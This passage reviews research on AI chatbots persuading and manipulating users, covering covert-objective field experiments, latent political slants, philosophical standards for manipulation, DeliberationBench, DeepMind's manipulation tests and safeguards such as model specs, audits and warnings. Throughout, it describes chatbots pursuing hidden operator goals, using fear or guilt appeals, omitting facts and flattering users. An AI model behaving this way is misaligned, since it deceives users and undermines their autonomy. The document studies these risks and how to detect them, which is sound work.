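The data partly support the point about users leaving. People who used even the restrained chatbot found it slightly more biased than the control group found theirs, by 0.12 standard deviations, and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them, by 0.13. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. Their answers may not predict whether they would actually leave, especially if they depended on the service for work.

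Persuasion can also become less effective when people notice it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. That would limit a company's ability to persuade people if its slant became public knowledge. But participants in the main experiment easily recognised the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them, and it still changed their beliefs a lot.

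A chatbot doesn't have to look for chances to discuss a subject when users raise it themselves, but users seem to raise elections infrequently. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own service, 0.7 per cent of conversations concerned the midterms.

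Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75 per cent of the conversations with Claude. Someone who has ten conversations a week would average a little more than one on these topics every two weeks, which is much more contact than the covert group had with universal basic income. Some people will have many such conversations and others none, and the researchers expect the most politically engaged users to be the hardest to persuade. The objection is also stronger outside politics. People ask chatbots directly which product to buy or what to do about a symptom, and the field experiment didn't test whether a hidden objective would influence those answers.

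A second reply is that small shifts can matter when a chatbot has many users. Mor Naaman's team tested whether biased autocomplete suggestions influence the opinions of people writing short essays. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman says that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Velez and colleagues agree that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

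If a million voters used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on a ballot measure, a shift of 1 percentage point would mean that 10,000 of them changed sides, which would alter the margin by 20,000 votes. But the confidence interval for that shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the evidence is compatible with anything from a change of 74,000 votes in the intended direction to 32,000 in the opposite one. Universal basic income was also chosen as an easy case. Voters hold firmer views on well-known candidates and hear about them from many other sources. A company might be able to change a result this way, but this experiment doesn't establish that it could rely on doing so.

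The effect of years of use is harder to estimate. The effect showed no sign of growing within the eight weeks, and weekly surveys with one of the three questions found no detectable shift at any point. The researchers also replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet the covert effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. Both groups had so few of these conversations that the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of having 50.

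The social media experiment allows a rough guess at how the effects of repeated conversations add up. If a persuasive conversation moves someone by 0.10 standard deviations, they have one every three weeks, and 60 per cent of the accumulated effect survives each gap, the total would be 0.16 after the second conversation. It would level off at 0.25, a substantial shift, because forgetting would eventually cancel out each new gain. This estimate assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has tested. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the end of their experiment, but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

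The experiment also doesn't show how much a determined company could shift people's beliefs. The researchers used only a cautious system prompt. They neither trained the model to persuade nor gave it slanted sources, and they acknowledge that either might have a larger effect. Persuasion was probably easier than it would normally be, though, because the researchers paid people to keep using the service and deliberately steered them towards economic topics.

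The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. It is hard to change people's minds with occasional remarks in conversations about something else. Survey experiments are a better guide to what happens when someone asks a chatbot about a subject and keeps talking, though much of the effect is still likely to fade within weeks or months.

### Leanings that nobody asked for

A chatbot's training may also lead it to favour one side without any instruction to persuade. This leaning can affect every answer on the subject, even when the conversation offers no clear opportunity to persuade. The evidence on whether it changes users' opinions is mixed.

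In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read ones that GPT-4o had written in the role of a historian and teacher. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

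Readers averaged 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries and 3.47 after Wikipedia's, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a liberal slant, the difference doubled to 0.28. A conservative slant moved readers 0.13 standard deviations the other way. The default effect is small, and the researchers couldn't detect it among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The comparison can't show whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia was closer to a neutral account. Reading two ordinary summaries had a larger immediate effect than eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income, probably because the slant was in the text people had come to read.

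A model with a strong slant can influence people in conversation too. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Republicans and Democrats talk freely with versions of ChatGPT that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* explains that the researchers created the slant by secretly adding a line such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to each message. They didn't tell the chatbots to change anyone's mind, but the slanted versions still significantly influenced opinions on little-known subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Because the researchers instructed these versions to take a side, the experiment doesn't show how a model's ordinary leanings would affect people's opinions.

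The most direct test is a study by Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, whose conclusion changed in revision. The earlier version, *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (2025), reported that voters who discussed politics with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to share its preferences, even when they were only looking for information. The revised version, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, separates conversations in which the researchers told the model to argue for a side from those in which it behaved naturally. The average shift across both kinds was 3.5 points, and the instructed conversations accounted for it. In the natural conversations, the researchers found no effect, and their confidence interval excluded the smallest effect they had decided beforehand to count as meaningful.

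This is good evidence against a large effect in conversations about familiar policy issues. It doesn't contradict the history experiment, whose readers probably knew little about a 1919 strike and had few opinions about it. A chatbot's ordinary leanings may matter most on subjects where its summary is the first account someone reads.

A model's political leanings can also vary from question to question. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that a model that looked moderate overall could be to the left of committed Democrats on one question and to the right of committed Republicans on the next. Users could therefore learn little from a single label such as "left-leaning" about how a model might influence them on a particular question.

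## How to tell helping someone reason from manipulating them

Persuasion experiments measure how much a conversation with a chatbot changes people's beliefs, but we can't tell from that measurement whether the chatbot helped or manipulated them. Someone may change their mind about the closure of Mill Street after learning that it cut traffic injuries by two thirds, or after hearing an invented story about it. Telling help from manipulation requires a standard for good influence. Researchers have proposed several, and the same conversation can meet one and fail another.

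### Why "no influence" fails

The simplest standard would require an AI system to leave people's beliefs on disputed subjects unchanged. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, considers what would happen if a developer trained a model to meet it. The developer would have the model talk to many people about politics, measure how their voting intentions changed, and reward the model for keeping the change close to zero. This is feasible because developers already train models on people's ratings in much the same way.

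But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and this training would penalise those changes too. The model could improve its score by hiding important information, arguing against it or lying about it. In the worked example of three messages, the message that kept the user's belief at 55 scored best for leaving them undisturbed, although the evidence supported 30. If a friend then sent that user a good article and their belief started to fall towards 30, the model would score better by talking them out of what they had just read.

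Stray compares this to a known problem in robotics. If designers penalise a robot for any change in its surroundings since the start, it can score better by also stopping people from changing things.

He also rejects two other simple rules. Requiring every statement to be true would still allow paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Requiring objectivity doesn't tell a developer what to build, because someone still has to decide which facts matter most and how to interpret them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that AI systems can only approximate political neutrality, and that complete neutrality would not always be desirable.

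### Answers that both sides consider fair

Stray's alternative is *maximum equal approval*. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view. The best answer has the highest approval rate that both sides can reach together. If 80 per cent of supporters and 30 per cent of opponents approve of one answer, and 60 per cent of each side approve of another, the second is better. An answer may still change people's minds, as long as both sides accept it as fair.

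Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, generated eight answers to each, and asked 7,434 people how much they approved of four answers each. Answers with one short paragraph for each side most often came out best. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 per cent.

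Balanced answers also received nearly as much approval as one-sided answers received from people who already agreed with them, with a difference of less than 10 per cent. The models' ordinary answers were less balanced. On average, those from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama received more approval from the liberal side, while Grok's leaned different ways on different issues.

People's approval of an answer doesn't show that it's true, however. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, instead of questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would make answers more accurate, but they leave testing this to future research. People can't object to omissions they don't notice, so if neither side knows a relevant fact, an answer that leaves it out may score as well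 as one that includes it.

### Hidden influence

Philosophers have tried to define manipulation, but they have not agreed on what counts as manipulation or when it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats these as separate questions, as the PUPPET taxonomy does.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

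This definition works well for a chatbot that secretly plays on a user's fears to sell something. It also separates nutrition labels from other ways of getting people to eat better. Susser and colleagues don't consider a label manipulative, because it gives people information to think about. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, because it relies on people not noticing. Susser and colleagues add that manipulation can sometimes be justified if the benefit is large enough.

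The definition works less well for nagging. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the tactic nor the aim, yet many people would call this manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at covert ones, and that people who notice an influence can take it into account. That may be true of some guilt trips, but nagging can wear people down even when they know what is happening. A companion chatbot that pleads with its user not to log off could work the same way.

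### Bypassed reasoning and trickery

Another view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The standard example is subliminal advertising, which would do this if it worked as well as people imagine. But few influences bypass reasoning completely, so a strict version of this view would leave out guilt trips and exaggerated sales pitches. A loose version, which covers any influence that isn't rational, would include too much. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would count graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

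The conspiracy experiments are a difficult case for this view, because people seem to have reasoned about the misleading chatbot's false or one-sided evidence. The philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account covers this case, because it defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the decision. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and groundless suspicions, and a chatbot that invents a document to mislead its user does much the same.

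Noggle's account has trouble explaining why peer pressure can be manipulative. A teenager who smokes to keep her friends may be right that they would otherwise reject her, in which case nobody has tricked her into a mistake. Some philosophers therefore count pressure as a separate kind of manipulation, stronger than rational persuasion but weaker than coercion.

Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Noggle defines manipulation by what the influencer intends. This definition fits an operator who writes a secret instruction to mislead users. It is harder to apply to a model that became sycophantic because of how a company collected ratings, since the company may not have intended that result.

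### What a person would believe on reflection

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) avoids the problem of intentions by judging statements only by their effects. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's belief further from the one they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the relevant publicly available information and had enough time to think about it. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice further from the one they would endorse under those conditions.

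Suppose someone's belief in a claim is 50 out of 100, and it would be 70 under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that raises it to 60 is not deceptive, because it moves the belief closer to 70. A statement that lowers it to 40 or raises it to 95 is deceptive, because the belief started 20 points from 70 and ends up 30 or 25 points away.

This resembles the accuracy score in the worked example, but the target is the person's own considered belief instead of someone else's judgement of the evidence. Tarsney chose this target to avoid paternalism. If the standard were that people should believe what the evidence supports, an AI system might conceal the side effects of vaccines so that people correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. Its developers or regulators would also have to decide what was rational to believe on every disputed subject.

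The test works well for statements that are true but misleading. In one of Tarsney's examples, a car manufacturer advertises a safety award but doesn't mention that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. The ad is true, but a buyer who knew about both awards would probably be less impressed.

The test works less well for people who reason badly, because semi-ideal conditions guarantee information and time but not good judgement. Someone might see all the evidence about the moon landings and still believe they were faked. If a chatbot then changed that person's mind using accurate facts, the test would count its statements as deceptive.

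Lies that lead to the right conclusion can also pass the test. Costello and colleagues' chatbot made some false claims even when it argued against a conspiracy theory. If participants would have rejected the theory on reflection, those claims were not deceptive about the theory by this test. They could still be deceptive about a narrower question, such as whether a report the chatbot cited exists, so the result depends partly on which question the evaluator chooses.

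To apply the test directly, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs before they used the AI system, after they used it, and after they had studied the subject thoroughly. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of work for a single model and considers it unrealistic on a large scale.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

A cheaper approach is to use data from people who have already studied and discussed a subject. One source is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens state their views on a set of proposals, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their views again.

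*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, which covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of the polls' topics with their assigned model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone. Conversations on the polls' topics lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the people who had one said it had changed their views.

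For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after the chatbot conversations with the average shift in the deliberative poll. The two were positively correlated, both for the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). A *p*-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if there were none. The researchers found no such relationship among people who talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated some as much more enjoyable and accurate than others.

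People's views moved closer together in the polls but not in the chatbot conversations. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after the conversations. The rise is weak evidence that chatbots drive people apart, because the difference from the travel group could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed with the chatbots.

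Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible reason, since a chatbot may agree with its user more than a stranger with opposing views would. They did not test this. Poll participants also hear one another's arguments, while each chatbot user has a separate conversation.

The benchmark has the same limits as the polls. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and a different sample of citizens might have changed their minds in other ways. The researchers also left out immigration and other subjects on which the relevant information had changed since the polls.

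### Why DeliberationBench would make a bad training target

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to match the polls. They don't consider a perfect correlation ideal, but a correlation of zero, or especially a negative one, would be a reason to investigate. They also point out that a model could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, for instance by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side.

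Training could encourage manipulation. Suppose a deliberative poll raised average support for a wealth tax from 5 to 6 out of 10, and a developer rewards a model for producing the same rise in the average. The model could earn a perfect score by giving people balanced information that leads them to that result. It could also earn one by giving everyone a one-sided case for the tax that is just strong enough to raise support by one point, or by raising support by three points among half of its users and lowering it by one point among the other half.

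Training a model to match the polls would make their result a target to reach by any available means, like the sponsor's target of 80 in the worked example. A match would then mostly show that the training had worked, whereas without such training it is some evidence of how the model normally discusses politics.

Training could also keep a model from responding to new information. If later research showed that the tax raised much less money than expected, well-informed people might turn against it, but the model would still score best by raising support to 6. A chatbot might even inform people better than the original poll did, and the resulting difference would lower its score. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one at a time, especially if they benefit the company that made the model.

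One plan is to test each new model on simulated users and recruit people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. This would make testing much cheaper, but simulated citizens have been poor predictors of whether discussion brings people together, the outcome on which chatbots and deliberative polls differed.

### Google DeepMind's tests for manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason. It tests both how a model tries to influence people, which it calls *process harm*, and what happens to them, which it calls *outcome harm*. It considers an attempt to manipulate someone harmful even if it fails.

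The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They then learned more about the funds, divided the money again, and chose whether to stake part of a real bonus on their decision.

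Participants learned about the subject in one of three ways:

- A chatbot had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- A chatbot had the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to use those tactics, and it was not allowed to deceive people or make up information.
- A set of cards, with no AI involved, presented arguments that favoured one option.

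Another AI model measured process harm by searching the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of the first chatbot's replies and 8.8 per cent of the second's. A model with a covert goal can therefore use such tactics without being told to.

The researchers measured outcome harm by counting how many people moved towards the promoted option or acted on it. In the public policy studies, both chatbots shifted beliefs more often than the cards did. There was no clear difference between the two chatbots, although one used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other. The chatbots were most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the second chatbot strengthened existing beliefs less often than the cards did. Results in India also differed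 from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a test in one country or on one subject may not apply elsewhere.

Some manipulative cues may even make a chatbot less persuasive. People whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while those whose chatbot disparaged other groups were more likely to. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may have appealed to guilt because the participant was already resisting. Still, they are consistent with the PUPPET study's finding that detectors of manipulative tactics hardly predicted how far beliefs moved.

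The outcome measure doesn't separate manipulation from fair persuasion. Someone who moved money after learning a true and relevant fact about the funds would count the same as someone who moved it out of fear. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this, so they call the measure "persuasive efficacy". They also couldn't ethically cause serious harm, so the funds and health supplements in the studies were fictitious.

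The process measure has a different gap because it counted only the eight cues, even though both chatbots hid their goal from the user in every conversation. Someone who follows Susser and colleagues would also be concerned about the hidden goal, including in the 91.2 per cent of the second chatbot's replies that contained no cue.

### Judging better without the system

Researchers can also judge a reasoning aid by what its users can do without it. Someone who has learned to reason better about a subject should make better judgements about new cases on their own. Researchers can test this on other questions with known answers, so they don't have to settle what users should believe about a disputed one.

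*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on recognising fake news. Sixty-seven people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated, in sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. After that, they judged new items without help.

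The chatbot was successful by the usual measure of persuasion. People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with its help than before the conversation, and when they had started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81 per cent of conversations.

Talking to the chatbot did not seem to teach people to recognise fakes themselves. At the start of the last session, before they talked to the chatbot, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first. That difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −15.3 to 1.7 points), but the interval includes improvements of only up to 1.7 points. On the new items that followed the conversations, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline came from failing to recognise fabricated news.

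The study is better evidence that people gained no lasting skill than that the chatbot damaged the skill they had. No group did the same task for four weeks without AI, so accuracy might have declined anyway as people became tired or careless. Rani and colleagues note that fatigue could explain part of the decline, since accuracy partly recovered between sessions. The sample was also small, and 28 of the original 105 participants dropped out.

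Over the four weeks, about a quarter of participants became more confident that the AI was teaching them, although the group's measured skill did not improve. An operator who relied on users' reports of how much they had learned could easily be misled.

When a chatbot asked guiding questions, people later tended to do better on fabricated items on their own (a correlation of 0.29), although they seemed to do slightly worse during the conversation. The researchers compared many strategies and did not assign them at random, so this finding needs further testing. If it holds up, a developer who scores a chatbot on how well users answer during the conversation might train it to stop asking questions that help users learn.

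This standard doesn't suit every use. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes needs the answer, not a lesson in finding it. Researchers also have to test people on both true and false claims. Otherwise, a chatbot that taught its users to distrust everything would appear to have made them better at spotting misinformation.

### One conversation, judged by each standard

Suppose Dana is deciding whether Mill Street should stay closed to cars. She asks a general-purpose assistant whose operator has secretly instructed it to favour the closure. The assistant correctly reports that after the closure, pollution fell by 30 per cent and injuries fell from 12 to 4. Dana has mentioned that she has a young daughter, and in one of its five replies the assistant urges her to picture the girl crossing the street amid the traffic it used to have. It leaves out the fall in shop sales, the extra traffic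 on neighbouring streets and the longer trips to the pharmacy for disabled residents.

Dana's support for the closure rises from 45 to 70 out of 100. If she had seen all the evidence and taken a weekend to think, she would have settled at 65. The town also held a deliberative poll, in which average support for the closure rose.

| Standard | Verdict on the conversation | What an auditor would need |
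|---|---|---|
| No influence | Bad, because her view moved by 25 points | Her ratings before and after |
| Equal approval | Probably bad, because opponents would notice the missing costs | Surveys of both sides |
| Hidden influence | Manipulative, because a concealed instruction plays on her fear | The system prompt and the conversation |
| Bypassed reasoning | Unclear, because she weighs real facts but also reacts to a frightening image | The conversation, and a view on which emotional appeals are fair |
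| Noggle's account | Manipulative if the operator wanted fear to distract her from the costs | The operator's intentions |
| Tarsney's test | Not deceptive about the closure, because she ends up 5 points from her considered view instead of 20 | What she would think on reflection |
| DeliberationBench | Reassuring, if users on average move the same way | A deliberative poll and many users' ratings |
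| DeepMind's process measure | One reply in five contains a manipulative cue | The conversation |
| DeepMind's outcome measure | Successful persuasion, because she changed sides | Her ratings before and after |
| Later judgement | Bad, if she is no better at judging the next street closure | A later test without the assistant |

The results differ most between hidden influence and Tarsney's test. Dana ends up close to the view she would have reached on her own, but only by luck, because the operator would have given the same instruction whatever that view was. If she had cared more about the pharmacy trips and would have settled at 40 on her own, the same conversation would have moved her from 5 points away from that view to 30 points away, and it would be deceptive by Tarsney's test. Even in the actual case, the conversation may be deceptive about a narrower question, such as whether the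 closure made anyone's life harder.

If the assistant had told Dana about its instruction, its influence would have been less hidden, but she still wouldn't have known about the extra traffic on neighbouring streets. If it had given her all seven findings but kept the instruction secret, she would have had no reason to wonder why it described some of them more warmly than others.

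## Which safeguards work, and what the law requires

Several safeguards could have protected Dana. The company that built the model could have trained it to reject the operator's secret instruction, and an outside auditor could have looked for it. A notice on the screen or a tool in her browser could have warned her, and a regulator could have fined the operator. The evidence for these safeguards is uneven. The truth constraint, one of the easiest to use, works only if the operator chooses to add it.

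### Developers' rules for their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. These rules constrain a model's objective by limiting what an operator can make it do.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its assistant never to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include hiding relevant facts and stressing some viewpoints while omitting others, so the rule covers misleading users with true statements as well as lying to them. The assistant may not pursue revenue for OpenAI either. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the assistant should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough.

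The rule is much looser about an operator's agenda. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop instructs the assistant to steer customers who ask about competitors towards the shop's own products, and OpenAI considers it right to comply. When an operator overrides the default of objectivity, the assistant normally shouldn't follow the instruction in a way that misleads the user. For example, if an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the assistant should mention that it can't answer in miles. But OpenAI made an exception for instructions that the operator has explicitly marked as confidential, and Dana's operator could have tried to use that exception. OpenAI also promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, but to enforce that promise, someone would have had to find the operator's instruction and decide that it counted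 as such manipulation.

Operators could not lift the rule on political persuasion. Under it, the assistant may write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but not a message designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. If a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate, it should give him general arguments rather than tailored ones, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the target. The rule probably prevents less than it seems to, since experiments have found tailored political messages only slightly more persuasive than general ones.

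OpenAI has made stronger promises about its own products. In an explanation of its approach, it says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, and that it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. The October 2025 rules also required the assistant to tell users when local law had led it to leave something out, and why. The Oversight Board later asked all AI companies to do something similar. People who use another company's product built on the same model don't get all of these promises, and they may not know which model they are talking to.

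OpenAI revised the rules again on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists five values that now organise the rules: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also changed some default behaviours, so the 2025 wording is a guide to OpenAI's approach but may not match its current rules. On the same day, the company made GPT-6's answers in ChatGPT less flattering for people who were on the free plan, on the cheap Go plan or not signed in. It did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans.

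Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models puts firmer limits on operators. It says Claude should have no hidden agendas and should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. Operators may restrict Claude's topics, give it a persona and keep their instructions confidential, but they may not make it work against its users. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should not deceive users in ways that damage their interests, or manipulate them through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. It may refuse to reveal a system prompt, but it should not deny having one.

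Under these rules, Claude should not have urged Dana to picture her daughter in traffic. It is less clear whether the rules also prohibited Claude from leaving out the fall in shop sales, because someone would first have to decide that the omission damaged Dana's interests.

### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI has tested its own models against the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations that cover 225 specific points in the Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following it.

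| Model | Responses that followed the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |

The trend is encouraging, although part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. The model that did the grading also got the best score, and it may have favoured answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test gives a trivial rule about style as much weight as a rule against deception. The test has fewer than three conversations for each point, so it can't show much about any single rule. The conversations also represent everyday use, so they don't show how a model responds to an operator trying to get round the rules. GPT-5.2's refusals in the conspiracy experiments are better evidence on that.

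OpenAI gives several reasons why models still break the rules, none of which requires anyone to intend to mislead users. Training may lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach the opposite behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

### Published prompts and outside audits

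If companies published their system prompts, users could read the operator's instructions, or rely on journalists and programmers to do so. The gap in Grok's published prompts shows that users can't assume published prompts are complete. Even a complete prompt would not reveal an objective that a developer had trained into the model.

Companies also have some good reasons for secrecy. OpenAI points out that a detailed instruction not to explain how to make a certain weapon may itself contain dangerous information. An outside auditor could read the confidential parts and report whether they contain an undisclosed aim.

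Auditors can also test a system from the outside. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for AI tools that help people decide what to trust, recommends "flip tests", in which the tester asks the same question twice and swaps only which organisation, ideology or client goes with which position. An auditor could describe two running shoes, then exchange their brand names and ask again. If the assistant recommends the same brand both times, its recommendation depends on the brand rather than the description.

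The smaller the slant, the more conversations an auditor needs to detect it. Suppose an assistant normally recommends a brand 20 per cent of the time, and a secret sponsorship raises that to 30 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need about 290 conversations with the sponsorship and 290 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the sponsorship raises the figure only to 22 per cent, the auditor would need about 6,500 of each. A program can run that many conversations, but an ordinary user could not.

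Knowing what to ask about is harder. An auditor who tests an assistant on abortion, taxes and running shoes won't discover an instruction about Mill Street. The annotators in the PUPPET study had the advantage of knowing which incentive to look for. Access to the system prompt and the training data would remove much of the guesswork, but an auditor usually gets it only if the company agrees or a law requires it.

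Public scores could give companies a reason to agree. Forethought proposes regular rankings of how well models avoid bias, flattery and manipulation, mainly for journalists and other people who advise the public. It suggests changing the tests from time to time so developers can't simply train their models to pass them.

### Labels and warnings

Another approach is to inform users about the system instead of changing it. Laws and proposals in the European Union and the United States include requirements to label AI-generated content. These labels inform people but don't seem to make the content less persuasive.

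*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment that Isabel Gallegos and colleagues ran with 1,601 Americans. Participants read a short AI-written argument about a policy that wasn't very divisive, such as paying salaries to college athletes. One group saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written it, another saw a label saying that a human expert had, and a third saw no label. The arguments moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels didn't significantly change this effect or how accurate participants thought the message was, even though 92 per cent of participants said they believed the label.

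Warning people that an AI is politically biased makes it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a citizen. Participants saw one of three notices or none, then exchanged three messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the view most economists hold and not to invent evidence. The researchers measured agreement with the misconception on a scale from 0 to 4.

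| Notice before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points |
| AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it | No clear difference from no notice |
| ChatGPT's training data leans towards the party you oppose | 0.93 points |
| The same, with facts and a photo linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party | 0.86 points |

The strongest warning reduced the effect by 28 per cent (confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent). It also cut the share of people who completely gave up their misconception from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

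The two experiments differ in many ways, including their topics, and only one involved a conversation. Gallegos and colleagues' label also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust. But a comparison within the second experiment avoids these problems. The warnings that named a side had a detectable effect, while the general notice about bias, which resembles the small print under many chatbots' answers, did not. The most likely explanation is that people discount a message when they think its source is working against them. "An AI wrote this" gives them no reason to think so, and neither does "AI can be biased", because the bias might favour their own side.

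The transcripts support this. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest or dismissing ChatGPT. People often respond this way when they defend their party against an opponent.

The warnings can also do harm. The chatbot in this experiment was correcting misconceptions, so a warning that made people resist it left more of them wrong. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave Republicans and Democrats opposite warnings about the same chatbot, and found no significant difference between the parties in how well the warnings worked. Republicans read that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers used only factual information and authentic photos, but showed each group only the half that would make it suspicious.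 Anyone who wants to protect a false belief from correction could select facts in the same way.

Participants who saw the strongest warning were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, which is a loss for people whose chatbot is meant to inform them.

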